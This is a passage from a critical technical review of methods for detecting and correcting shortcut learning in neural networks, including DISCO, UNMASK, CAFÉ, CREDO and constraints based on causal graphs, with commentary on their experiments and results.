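Here P(y) is the share of all training examples for which the network predicts y, P(y | s) is that share among the examples that contain s, and P(s, y) is the share of all examples that contain s and get the prediction y. The score is 0 if the phrase and the prediction are independent, −1 if they never occur together, and 1 if neither occurs without the other. If half the reviews are about books and all of those contain "this book", the phrase scores 1 for "positive". A phrase that occurs in only 1% of reviews scores 0.15 even if all of those reviews get the same prediction, so the measure favours common phrases.

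A phrase can have a high score even if the network does not react to it. Reviewers might write "the last half hour" mainly when they are complaining, and the network might respond only to the complaints. The third step therefore tests the phrase with an intervention. DISCO inserts the phrase into contexts from the training data for which the network gives each class a probability close to 0.5. If the average probability of the original prediction is above 0.7, the phrase becomes a rule. In the example, Zhang and colleagues combine "this book" with contexts such as "is on the table". If the network still mostly predicts "positive", the words "this book" cause the prediction.

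The table shows how many candidates survived each step for BERT, a widely used language network from 2018.

| Dataset | Task | Frequent sequences | After the association score | After the neutral contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | Sentiment of film reviews | 350 | 228 | 154 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of single sentences | 125 | 67 | 17 |
| MultiRC | Whether an answer fits a passage | 547 | 130 | 127 |
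| CLIMATE-FEVER | Whether a document is relevant to a claim | 272 | 79 | 77 |

Testing phrases in neutral contexts removed three quarters of the remaining candidates on SST-2 and a third on Movies, but only five of 209 on the other two datasets. Perhaps the association score had already removed the phrases that don't affect the network's predictions. The test may also be too easy to pass. The texts it produces are often ungrammatical, such as "i was supposed to be when or how this movie will be released", and a network may respond differently to nonsense than to real reviews. On MultiRC, one test inserted "of the world trade center" into a passage about flood plains. Stray words might make any answer look like a poor fit, so a prediction of "false" there is weak evidence of a shortcut.

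### Whether DISCO finds planted phrases

To test DISCO, Zhang and colleagues put meaningless phrases at the start of training examples. On MultiRC, for instance, "one two three four" usually appeared with the label "true" and "ten nine eight seven" with "false". They set the contamination rate, the share of examples that contained a planted phrase, to 20% or 80%. They set the bias, the share of those examples that had the phrase's usual label, to 60% or 90%. This gave four settings for each dataset.

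With high contamination and high bias, DISCO found the planted phrases on every dataset except SST-2. On MultiRC it found all of them. High bias helped more than high contamination, which fits the formula. Suppose the network predicts each of two labels half the time and its predictions match the labels in the data. A phrase in 10% of the examples with a bias of 90% scores 0.24, but one in 40% of the examples with a bias of 60% scores only 0.13.

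A phrase with a bias of 60% is also a poor shortcut, because a network that follows it is wrong in 40% of the cases where it appears. The network may not have learned it. The detection rate thus depends on both whether the network learned the phrase and whether DISCO detected it. As evidence that the network learned the phrases, Zhang and colleagues compare DISCO's rules with importance scores for individual words, but this provides little evidence about phrases that DISCO missed. It's therefore hard to tell whether the weaker result on SST-2 reflects a failure of the method.

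The ordinary test set can't show whether a network relies on the planted phrases, because Zhang and colleagues left them out of it. A network could rely completely on "one two three four" whenever it appears and still do well on texts without it. The researchers report that planting the phrases had minimal effect on test performance, but they write in the abstract that the planted shortcuts caused an 18.8% loss of performance. They don't reconcile the two statements. The larger figure might come from a single setting, but without an explanation it isn't good evidence of how much harm the shortcuts did.

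The experiment also suits DISCO particularly well. Each planted shortcut was a fixed sequence of words that occurred often, which is what DISCO's first step searches for. DISCO would have missed a shortcut based on review length. Because the researchers counted only how many planted phrases DISCO recovered, the experiment does not show how many of its other rules were false alarms.

### Why a phrase that passes may be harmless

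Zhang and colleagues give "the best movie → positive" as one example of a rule. Even a network that understands reviews perfectly should follow this rule, because adding "the best movie" to a text with no clear sentiment does make it sound positive. The test with neutral contexts shows that the phrase influences the network, but not whether the reason for that influence is good or bad. To determine that, the investigator needs a domain rule, such as "the words 'because he's' carry no sentiment".

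Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave this decision to people. They showed rules from networks trained on the original, unaltered data to four machine learning developers and asked each of them which rules were "wrong reasons" for a prediction. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On MultiRC the four agreed completely, probably because many of the rules there consisted of fragments like "? I!". On CLIMATE-FEVER, kappa was at least 0.54 for two of the three types of network. For one network on SST-2 it was −0.041, slightly worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to very short rules such as "n't → negative". It is easy to see why people disagree about that one, since "isn't" is more common in complaints but also appears in "isn't bad". (Whether explanations help people find faults they don't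 already know about is a separate question, which calls for studies of its own.)

Another type of test requires more domain judgement. The investigator rewrites the text to remove the phrase while keeping the correct label the same. For example, "This is the best movie of the year" might become "no film this year comes close". A network that responds to the sentiment still predicts "positive", whereas one that relies on the exact words becomes less confident. The test with neutral contexts measures whether the phrase is enough to produce the prediction, while this one measures whether the phrase is necessary for the prediction when the meaning is still there.

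### Shortcuts written as small programs

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) builds a procedure around such minimal edits. A language model first reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might act as shortcuts. For each pattern, the model writes a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The code can express patterns that a list of phrases cannot, such as "the second sentence is more than 1.5 times as long as the first". A computer can then check the pattern on hundreds of thousands of examples without further judgement about what the description means.

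The earlier *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) also uses language models, but it describes a classifier's systematic errors in ordinary sentences. Menon and Srivastava report that people interpreted errors better with these descriptions than with groups of examples. But someone still has to decide whether a new text fits a description, and two readers may disagree.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied their procedure to MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The network decides whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The language model proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 pairs, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. The researchers then tested whether each pattern was associated with a label in one part of the data, repeated the test in another part, and kept the ten best.

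So far this shows only that the data contain these patterns. To find out whether a network uses them, they first looked at examples where the pattern points to the wrong label, and checked whether the network chose that label more often than usual. They then tested minimal edits, in which the language model GPT-4o rewrote each example to remove the pattern. Code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the relationship between the sentences had not changed. They measured the average change in the probability that the network gives to the pattern's usual label.

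The table shows five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern, so 1 means no association. The changes are in percentage points and appear to be for BERT.

| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Change after the edit | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Implies | 3.5 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
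| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neither | 3.3 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| The hypothesis contains a negation | Contradicts | 2.9 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradicts | 3.4 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradicts | 10.0 | −7.4 | No | No |

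BERT used nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a later network of similar design, used six. The results were the same for all three random seeds.

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a network does not necessarily exploit a strong association in the data. This is true, but the row is weak evidence for it. The average drop of 7.4 points is larger than for two patterns that passed. The pattern occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so there were probably too few examples for a statistically significant result. The three patterns that only BERT used are better evidence, because RoBERTa's probabilities changed by less than three points.

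Unlike in DISCO's experiment, nobody planted the shortcuts in this one. Earlier studies had shown that networks trained on MNLI overuse shared words and negation, and Ravuru and Srivastava treat recovering these patterns as a sign that their procedure works. But those studies had long been public, and the language model that proposed the patterns may well have trained on them, which would make the patterns easier to find. A new planted shortcut would avoid this problem because no published text would mention it.

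### What a minimal edit changes

An edit can alter more than the pattern it is meant to remove. Two sentences about the same event usually share more than two words once you count "the" and "is", so removing that overlap often requires rewriting much of the pair. The new version may be harder to judge even for a careful reader, which could explain some of the 15-point drop. The editing model also removed several patterns together, since they often occur in the same pair. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe each drop as an upper limit on the effect of one pattern.

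Some edits also change the correct answer, as six did in a check of 100 accepted edits. If a network correctly and confidently changed its answer for those six, this alone could lower the average probability by up to six points, almost as much as the smallest drops in the table. But RoBERTa's probabilities barely moved for three of the patterns, so changed labels probably explain little of BERT's drop on those patterns, provided that the edits for the two networks were equally good.

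The sentiment experiments show the advantage of keeping the label fixed. On SST-2 and IMDB, another set of film reviews, the language model proposed patterns such as the presence of "bad" or "worst", which were strongly associated with the labels. Ravuru and Srivastava had enough examples to test 13 of these patterns. When they replaced the words but kept the sentiment, BERT's probabilities changed by less than one percentage point on average, and none of the patterns counted as a shortcut. They had expected this because words like "bad" express sentiment, which the network should detect. DISCO's test would probably have kept some of these patterns. The sentiment results come from one network and one random seed.

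The result is less clear on CivilComments, a set of online comments that people labelled as toxic or not. Networks trained on it tend to treat the mere mention of a religion or ethnic group as a sign of toxicity. Six of the ten patterns the procedure selected contained words for such groups. Together they covered six of the eight identities recorded in the dataset, missing only "male" and "female", although the language model had no access to those records. Both networks used all ten patterns. For BERT, removing religious words lowered the probability of "toxic" by 43 percentage points.

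The largest drop, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Ravuru and Srivastava count this pattern as spurious, but insults are surely a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic. It is also hard to remove every insult without making the comment less toxic, and the editor often removed several patterns at once. Someone with a view about what makes a comment toxic still has to separate the legitimate patterns in the list, such as insults, from the spurious ones, such as the names of religions.

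### Using the patterns for repair

Because each pattern is a piece of code, it can also sort the training examples into groups, for example toxic comments that mention a religion and harmless ones that do. Ravuru and Srivastava made these groups equal in size and retrained only the last layer of the network on them. They measured success by the lowest accuracy in any of 16 groups, one for each combination of label and identity. BERT's lowest group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study that used identity labels written by people had reached a lowest group accuracy of 70.1%.

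The language model's proposals contributed to this gain. Replacing them with the ten single words most strongly associated with a label gave an accuracy of only 64.8% in the worst group. All ten words were insults, so balancing the data on them did not directly address religions or ethnic groups. The causal check added less. Retraining with all ten patterns gave 70.7%, and dropping the one that had failed a stricter version of the edit test gave 71.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between random seeds.

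The results also depend heavily on the repair method. On CivilComments, a second method, which trains the network alongside a simple model of the shortcuts, worked better with the ten insults (69.3%) than with the proposed patterns (66.0%). On MNLI, retraining the last layer did not help, but a variant of the second method did. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, a test set in which shared words are misleading, from 52.4% to 65.0%, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.5% on HANS and gained 4.1 points.

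This approach works only for shortcuts that someone can write as a simple function of the text. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it cannot handle topic or style. Images are even harder because their contents are difficult to define in terms of pixels.

### Rules for the images that a network gets wrong

One solution is to describe each image in words first. Collevati, Eiter and Higuera, in *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, search such descriptions for rules about where a vision network fails. They planted a gap in the training data rather than a shortcut. They generated 10,000 artificial scenes, each with three to six vehicles, and made five types of vehicle so rare that each accounted for 0.05% of all vehicles, or roughly 20 examples.

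Rarity alone did not cause errors. When the network only had to tell air vehicles from land vehicles, it recognised every vehicle in both classes, because a rare utility bike looks enough like other land vehicles. The researchers therefore also put similar-looking types in different classes. When utility bikes were labelled "urban bicycle" and mountain bikes "sports bicycle", the network recognised only 80% of urban bicycles. This comparison confirmed that the planted fault was present before the search began.

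The search uses inductive logic programming, a family of methods that look for logical rules that cover one set of examples and exclude another. Here the first set consists of the images that the network got wrong and the second of those it got right. A description lists each vehicle with its type, colour, size, material and direction. One of the resulting rules, in ordinary notation, was

hard(image) ← the image contains a utility bike that faces north.

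Collevati and colleagues compared three programs for this task. In the artificial scenes, performance had been poor on nine classes from three sets. FOLD-R++ found the rare vehicle type in all nine. Popper was the fastest and produced the fewest rules, but missed it in three. FastLAS could find subtle patterns but sometimes ran out of time. On photographs from ImageNet, which included four rare vehicle types, FastLAS found all four, FOLD-R++ found three and Popper found one. However, FastLAS produced 408 rules, so the researchers had to look for the features that most of the rules shared.

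They then added images that matched the rules and continued training the network. After 500 new images of each vehicle type covered by a rule, the network recognised 94% of urban bicycles, and after a second round it recognised 98%. On the photographs, overall accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.6%, although accuracy for vans fell from 88.0% to 85.8%.

These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same validation images to find the rules, choose the best version of the network and measure the improvement. They also did not compare their choice of images with simpler choices, such as utility bikes facing in all directions. For the photographs, the repair restored each rare type to the same number of images as the others, which anyone could have done after counting the images of each type.

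The direction in the rule is more interesting because the researchers didn't plant it. They made utility bikes rare whichever way they faced. Perhaps a utility bike looks most like a mountain bike from the front or the back. But the rule only describes where errors were common, and they might have another cause. Since a program draws the scenes, the researchers could have rendered the same bike facing north and then east to see whether the network's answer changed.

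The method also needs information beyond the network's own labels. Its descriptions included the vehicle type "utility bike", which the labels did not, and no rule could have named the type if the descriptions had left it out. For the photographs, a language model wrote the descriptions and people corrected them. The validation set also contained every type equally often. If utility bikes had been as rare there as in the training data, only about six of its 2,500 images would have shown one, probably too few to support a rule.

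### Influence that survives the removal of a variable

Each method so far has searched for an unknown fault, but sometimes the investigator already knows which variable the network should not use and wants to check that a repair has worked. Mazhar and Galhotra's *CAFÉ* gives the example of a lender whose network predicts loan defaults from income, credit score, location and commuting distance. A new policy forbids using location, so the lender retrains the network without it. Any test that changes only the location now finds no effect, because location is no longer an input. But when an applicant moves house, the commuting distance changes, which changes the prediction.

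CAFÉ therefore measures the total effect, using a causal graph that the investigator supplies. For each record it sets the forbidden variable to two different values, updates the variables that depend on it, and compares the two predictions. If x₀ and x₁ are the two versions of a record x, the remaining influence on a network M is

I(M) = average over all records of |M(x₁) − M(x₀)|.

The absolute value prevents increases for some people from cancelling decreases for others.

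To update the other variables, CAFÉ estimates how they depend on the forbidden variable and keeps each person's difference from that estimate. Suppose people in the city centre commute 5 kilometres on average and people in the suburbs 25. Someone in the centre who commutes 8 kilometres is 3 above the average, so after a move to the suburbs CAFÉ gives her a commute of 28. If the predicted risk rises by 0.2 percentage points per kilometre, the move raises the risk by 4 percentage points. Her income stays the same, because in this graph location and income are related only through a common cause.

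Mazhar and Galhotra tested CAFÉ on data from two published simulations, Insurance and ALARM, whose causal graphs and equations are known. For each simulation, they produced 60 networks using four methods meant to remove a variable's influence, and confirmed from the true equations that some influence remained in every network. They also produced 15 clean networks that used neither the variable nor anything that depends on it. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm, with Insurance first and ALARM second.

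| Test | Networks retrained without the variable | All 60 networks | Clean networks (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the variable itself | 0% / 0% | 75% / 75% | 0% / 0% |
| Estimate the average effect from observed data and the same graph | 47% / 0% | 50% / 2% | 0% / 7% |
| Try to guess the variable from the predictions | 13% / 7% | 27% / 12% | 33% / 13% |
| CAFÉ | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

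Retraining without the variable left 84% of its influence in place on Insurance and 93% on ALARM, and the direct tests missed all of it. CAFÉ scored perfectly, but the test was easy for it. With the correct graph, a clean network receives two identical inputs and must give the same answer to both, so a false alarm is impossible. CAFÉ also raised an alarm at any influence above zero, so it should find nearly every network that has some. A harder test was to rank the variables in each simulation by their remaining influence. CAFÉ ordered 92% to 93% of pairs correctly, compared with at most 71% for the other methods.

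An association is poor evidence here because a clean network's predictions can still reveal the forbidden variable if both depend on something else, as the third row of the table shows. In an experiment with chest X-rays, Mazhar and Galhotra gave hospital and scanner style a common cause but no effect on each other. The hospital could be partly recovered from the network's internal values, but changing it had no effect on the prediction, and CAFÉ correctly reported zero effect. When they made the hospital determine the scanner style, CAFÉ detected the effect that remained after they removed the hospital's name from the input.

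A single average would hide some of the planted faults. In one, a variable raised the prediction by 0.53 along one path and lowered it by 0.50 along another. The total effect was close to zero, so a lender who tolerates small effects would have approved the network. Measuring each path separately revealed both effects. In another, a variable influenced predictions only for a group that made up 10% of the population. Its average effect was 0.076 across everyone but 0.39 within that group.

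Mazhar and Galhotra trained a network on real census data to predict income, then retrained it without the column for sex. Using CAFÉ, they estimated that 94% of the influence of sex remained. Most of this is easy to explain, since another column records whether someone is a husband or a wife. The estimate can't be checked against a known true value, and it depends on a rough ordering of the variables that the researchers supplied. Whether the remaining influence is a fault depends on whether the policy forbids any influence of sex or only the use of the column itself.

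Errors in the graph can cause false alarms or missed shortcuts. When the researchers added a false arrow from the forbidden variable to one that the clean networks used, CAFÉ wrongly flagged 93% of those networks for Insurance and 80% for ALARM. An investigator can trace such an alarm to the arrow and reconsider whether the arrow is correct. Deleting the arrow to the most important dependent variable caused no misses, but only because the forbidden variable also had influence along other paths. If the graph had omitted every path, CAFÉ would have left all the dependent variables unchanged and passed a network that still used the forbidden information.

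## Experiments on correcting a network with causal knowledge

Dropping a forbidden variable can leave its influence in place, and collecting better training cases is often impossible. An investigator who knows what the network should have learned can also build that knowledge into training by adding a penalty to the loss, cutting connections, or training internal units to behave like particular variables. These methods require different amounts of knowledge, and only some guarantee that the network will conform to it.

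### Penalising reliance on the wrong inputs

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) put a small grey square in a random corner of every training picture of a handwritten digit. They set the square's brightness to 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so that a network could use the square as a shortcut to identify the digit. In the test pictures, the square's brightness was random. A small network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. A network of the same design scored 96% on ordinary pictures without squares.

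To correct the network, somebody marks which inputs should not matter in each training example. Ross and colleagues write these marks as a table A, where A_nd is 1 if input d is irrelevant in example n and 0 otherwise. They then minimise

L = Σ_n Σ_k −y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i².

The first term is the usual loss for the predicted probabilities ŷ of the classes k, and the last is the usual penalty on large weights θ. The new middle term penalizes the square of the slope of the log probabilities with respect to each marked input.

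With two classes, the penalty is (1 − 2p)²b², where p is the probability of one class and b is the rate at which its log-odds change with the marked input. The penalty is zero when p = 1/2 and close to b² when the network is confident, so a network can make confident predictions without a penalty only if b is zero. Ross and colleagues considered the opposite approach, forcing the slopes to be large for relevant inputs, but nobody knows in advance how large those slopes should be.

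Marking the squares as irrelevant returned test accuracy to the level for ordinary pictures. A second experiment combined medical records with measurements of iris flowers, so that both predicted the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but barely changed the accuracy of a network trained with the penalty.

Marking every example is laborious, so Ross and colleagues tested how few they could mark. They made small coloured images that two rules classified equally well, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Ordinary networks always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, made the networks switch to the top-row rule. Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them. With too few marks or too weak a penalty, the networks used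 a mixture of both rules.

As with Janzing's penalty, validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing the penalty's strength, λ₁, because the validation pictures contain the same squares. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction loss. In their tests, an error of a factor of ten in λ₁ made little difference, but a far larger value reduced accuracy to chance.

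The penalty also constrains the network only near the training examples. The squares had ten levels of brightness, 25 units apart, so a network's response to brightness could be flat at each level and steep in between. Such a network would incur no penalty and still use the square to predict the digit. The recovery in test accuracy shows that this did not happen here, but a low penalty alone would not have shown it.

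When nobody knows which inputs to mark, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of networks. After training each one, they mark the inputs with the largest slopes and train the next network to avoid them. For the digits with squares, the second network matched the ordinary accuracy, though some later ones went back to using the squares. An expert would then choose among the networks, which may be easier than writing down the right reasons in advance.

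### Matching an expected effect

Marking an input as irrelevant expresses only the domain rule that the input has no effect. CREDO, the method of Kancheti and colleagues, also handles effects that rise, fall or follow a curve.

It rests on a short derivation. In the earlier notation, the average direct effect of an input T is

E[f(t, Z, W)] − E[f(t*, Z, W)],

where E is the average over records. The second term does not change with t, so the slope of the effect is E[∂f/∂t], the average slope of the network itself. An investigator can therefore compare slopes and never needs to choose a baseline. This suits experts who know the shape of an effect but not its level. The penalty is

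R = (1/N) Σ_j max{0, ‖∇_j f ⊙ M − δG_j‖₁ − ε}.

- N is the number of training records, and j is one of them.
- ∇_j f is the table of the network's slopes at record j, with a row for each output and a column for each input.
- M is a table of the same size, with 1 where the expert knows the effect and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries, which removes the slopes the expert has no opinion about.
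- δG_j holds the slopes that the expert expects.
- ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences, and ε is the total difference that the investigator tolerates.

Training minimises the prediction loss plus λ₁R. The faulty BMI network, 28 − 2c, has a slope of −2 for calorie intake, but the true slope is +4, so each runner adds |−2 − 4| = 6 to the sum when ε = 0. If the expected slope is zero, the formula penalises any reliance on the input. Ross and colleagues use a similar penalty, but with squares instead of absolute values.

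The slope for a total effect has to include the mediators' response, which Kancheti and colleagues estimate with a separate linear model for each mediator.

The penalty is stricter than the derivation requires because it compares slopes record by record, so a network cannot satisfy it with errors that cancel in the average. But because it uses a single expected curve for every record, it also penalises a correct network if the effect differs between people.

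Kancheti and colleagues measured the error in each effect as the typical distance between the network's curve and the expected one. The table gives some of their results for direct effects. SANGIOVESE is a simulation of grape growing, and Boston and AutoMPG contain house prices and the fuel economy of cars, respectively. In each case the network predicted whether the outcome was above average.

| Data | Input and expected effect | Error before | Error after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
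|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANGIOVESE | Potassium: none | 0.216 | 0.000 | 82.95% | 82.60% |
| SANGIOVESE | Acid: lowers yield | 0.600 | 0.064 | 82.95% | 82.60% |
| Boston | Rooms: raise price | 0.994 | 0.036 | 88.2% | 85.3% |
| Boston | Crime: lowers price | 0.520 | 0.145 | 88.2% | 85.3% |
| AutoMPG | Engine size: lowers miles per gallon | 1.144 | 0.212 | 88.05% | 87.34% |

The last row shows a clear case of debugging. The ordinary network's curve for engine size had a correlation of −0.945 with the expected one, so the network had learned that larger engines go with better fuel economy. After training with the penalty, the correlation was 0.977. The penalty added little computing time, increasing the time for 100 passes through the Boston data from 36.0 to 40.4 seconds.

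The errors for SANGIOVESE are more informative than the others because the equations behind the simulation give the true effects. For the real data, Kancheti and colleagues knew only the direction or general shape of the effects. They tried several slopes, kept the one that gave the best validation accuracy, trained with it, and measured the error against the same curve. A small error on the real data therefore shows that the penalty made the network fit the chosen curve, but not that the network learned the true effect.

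Choosing a slope by validation accuracy can work. Kancheti and colleagues tried eleven slopes in a simulation where the true slope was 2, and a slope of 2 gave the best accuracy. But the method fails for the runners, because for every slope imposed on calorie intake, some slope on mileage compensates exactly, and validation accuracy stays the same. The expert therefore has to supply the slope when the data are most misleading.

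A penalty also has to be balanced against the prediction loss, so it may not remove an effect completely. When Kancheti and colleagues tried to remove the direct effects of two sensitive variables on Boston house prices, one effect fell from 0.10 to 0.00, but the other fell only from 0.39 to 0.23. Removing a direct effect also does not always make outcomes more equal. In data on reoffending, they penalised the direct effect of race and compared how often each group received a positive prediction. The ratio between groups, which is 1 when the rates are equal, improved from 0.63 to 0.82 for Native Americans but worsened from 0.95 to 0.84 for Asians.

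### What a loss of accuracy means

The correction appears to have lowered accuracy on the Boston data from 88.2% to 85.3%, but this is at best a rough estimate of its effect. Both percentages fit a test set of 102 records, about a fifth of the data. If the test set was that size, the corrected network made three more mistakes than the original.

Even a reliable drop in accuracy would be ambiguous. A network that stops using a shortcut should lose some accuracy on data where the shortcut helps, but it would also lose accuracy if the expert's rule were false. In *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) distinguish between accuracy on data from the usual source and accuracy after an intervention, and note that discouraging shortcuts often reduces accuracy on the usual data. Telling a lost shortcut from a false rule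 requires a test set designed for that purpose.

Kancheti and colleagues instead added random noise to the test inputs. On AutoMPG, the table compares the ordinary network with the corrected one.

| Variance of the noise | Ordinary network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86.07% | 84.80% |
| 0.5 | 79.74% | 83.54% |
| 1.0 | 68.35% | 79.74% |

All six figures are consistent with a test set of 79 cars. If that was its size, the corrected network got one more car wrong at the lowest noise level and nine more right at the highest. That gain of nine is encouraging, though chance could account for a fair part of it. On SANGIOVESE, the corrected network did better at every noise level, but never by more than 1.6 points.

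Noisy inputs are a poor test of whether a network follows the domain rule. Noise changes a network's predictions less if its slopes are gentler, whether or not those slopes have the right sign. A better test of the rule about engine size would use cars whose engines are unusually large or small for their weight.

### Cutting connections

A network cannot use an input directly if all the weights leading from it are zero. *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks* (Russo and Toni, 2022) uses this fact to let an expert object to what a network has learned. The method builds on CASTLE, an earlier design in which one network predicts every variable, including the target, from all the others. Each prediction has its own input weights, but all the predictions share the later layers.

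1. Train the joint network. Its loss includes a term that is zero only if the arrows between variables form no loops.
2. For each pair of variables, compute w_ik = √(Σ_j θ_ijk²), the combined size of the weights that carry variable i into the prediction of variable k through the hidden units j.
3. Draw an arrow from i to k if w_ik is larger than both w_ki and a threshold τ.
4. Show the graph to the expert, who can change τ or delete arrows.
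5. Set the weights for every missing arrow to zero and retrain the rest.
6. Repeat until the expert has no more objections.

Suppose the weights from income into the prediction of age are 0.6 and 0.8, and those from age into the prediction of income are 0.3 and 0.4. The combined sizes are 1.0 and 0.5, so the graph has an arrow from income to age. An expert would delete the arrow because income does not affect age.

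Russo and Toni applied the method to census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The first graph showed income as a cause of age and sex, among other things. Acting as the expert, they deleted every arrow that led to age, sex, race or native country, which reduced the graph from 46 arrows to 30.

The deletions made the graph more sensible, but none of the removed arrows led to income. The same set of weights therefore carried information into the income prediction before and after, and the deletions could affect that prediction only through the shared layers. Consistent with this, predictive performance was identical to two decimal places with and without the deletions, for every size of training set.

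Deleting the arrow from income to age also left the network without an arrow from age to income. Because the first graph had an arrow from income to age, the procedure had already set the weights from age to income to zero, and they stayed at zero after the expert deleted the arrow. Someone who objects that income can't cause age probably believes that age affects income, and would want to reverse the arrow. Russo and Toni list the ability to require an arrow as future work.

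### Where the gains came from

The census predictions improved on those of the original CASTLE network. Russo and Toni measured the chance that a network ranks a random high earner above a random low earner. With 20,000 training records, this chance rose from 0.76 to 0.86, while the number of arrows fell from 210 to 46. On credit data, the method kept only 85 of 552 arrows, and performance fell by at most 0.01.

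A program, rather than an expert, produced these gains by trying 10 to 15 thresholds for pruning weak connections on each dataset and keeping the graph that gave the best predictions. Knowledge about cause and effect made little difference. When Russo and Toni applied only common-sense rules to the census data, such as that nothing causes a person's age, performance stayed within 0.02 of CASTLE's.

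The improvement of "up to 2.4x" claimed in the abstract comes from California house prices with 100 training records, where the average squared error fell from 7.05 to 2.94. The threshold search chose the graph here too. The main table marks the difference as highly significant, but the appendix gives p = 0.123. The difference was not statistically significant because the errors varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 12.81 for CASTLE).

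On the smaller training sets, both networks did worse than predicting the average house value for every district. That prediction would have an error of about 1.3, the variance of the house values when measured in units of $100,000. CASTLE's error also rose from 2.33 to 4.91 as the training set grew from 500 to 5,000 records, which suggests that its training was unstable. With 20,000 records, both networks beat the average, and CASTLE had the lower error, 0.66 against 1.02.

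In simulations with a known causal graph, Russo and Toni could supply knowledge that was certainly true. Giving the network 20% of the true arrows helped it recover more of the others when data were scarce, but did not significantly improve its predictions.

### Arrows that depend on units

The expert's objections are useful only if the arrows reflect what the data can show about causes. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, question this for methods that search for graphs by continuous optimisation, as CASTLE does with its loop term. In typical simulations, each variable combines the effects of its causes with added noise, so variance tends to grow along the arrows. Some of these methods perform well because of this pattern, and a simple baseline can match them.

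When the direction of an arrow is chosen by comparing weights, changing only a variable's units can reverse it. Suppose T and Z both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The best weight for predicting Z from T is 0.5, and so is the best weight for predicting T from Z, so the comparison favours neither direction. If Z is recorded in units a tenth of the size, its values become ten times as large. The weights become 5 and 0.05, and the comparison gives an arrow from T to Z. With units ten times as large as the original ones, the arrow goes from Z to T.

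The usual remedy is to standardise the data by rescaling every variable to variance 1. Reisach and colleagues found that the same algorithms then failed to recover the true graph. Russo and Toni, aware of this criticism, standardised their simulated data and describe their results as conservative for that reason. But Reisach and colleagues also found that such simulations leave a pattern in the covariances that a method can exploit even after standardisation, so the results may still be somewhat too favourable. Nobody knows the true graph for the census data, and the arrows from income to age and sex are a reason for doubt.

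*Enhancing the Performance of Neural Networks Through Causal Discovery* uses a related search to draft its graph, so the same caution applies, but the expert has more control because she can add arrows as well as delete them before the network is built. The network has one unit for each variable, and its connections follow the arrows. For the graph dogs → miles → BMI, it would have no direct connection from dogs to BMI. The loss counts errors in both predicted mileage and predicted BMI. When a change to the weights would reduce one error but increase the other, the training procedure removes the conflicting part of the change. The paper reports better predictions than competing methods on a range of public datasets and attributes much of the gain to the expert's corrections and to known numerical relationships.

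Setting a variable's weights to zero guarantees that the network does not use it directly, which a penalty cannot guarantee. The variable can still influence a prediction through inputs that depend on it, as the example of location and commuting distance showed.

### Training internal parts to act as variables

So far the expert's knowledge has concerned measured inputs. For a picture, she may know how the answer depends on the objects in it but not how it depends on the pixels. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) handles this case by assigning groups of internal units to the variables of a causal model and training each group to behave like its variable.

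They define "behave like" using a swap called an interchange intervention. The investigator runs the network on one input, the source, and records the values of the chosen units. She then runs it on another input, the base, but overwrites those units with the recorded values. She makes the same swap in the causal model. If the network and the causal model give the same output for every pair of inputs, the units play the role of the variable.

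Their smallest example is a network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b, h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b, output = h₁ + h₂ − 1,

and answers "true" if the output is positive. It is right for all four inputs. For example, when a and b are both true the output is 0.05, and when only a is true it is −0.5.

In the causal model, one variable records whether a is true and another records whether b is true. The alignment assigns h₁ to the first and h₂ to the second. If the base is "a false, b true" and the source is "a true, b false", replacing the first variable's value in the base with its value from the source makes both variables true, so the causal model outputs "true". The same swap in the network takes h₁ = 0.45 from the source and keeps h₂ = 0.5 from the base. The output is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, which means "false".

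The network fails this test because h₁ does not depend on a alone. When both inputs are true, b contributes 0.05 to h₁ and a contributes 0.05 to h₂, and the network needs both contributions to get above zero. Of the 32 possible swaps, it gets six wrong. The training method treats the causal model's answer as the correct label for the swapped run:

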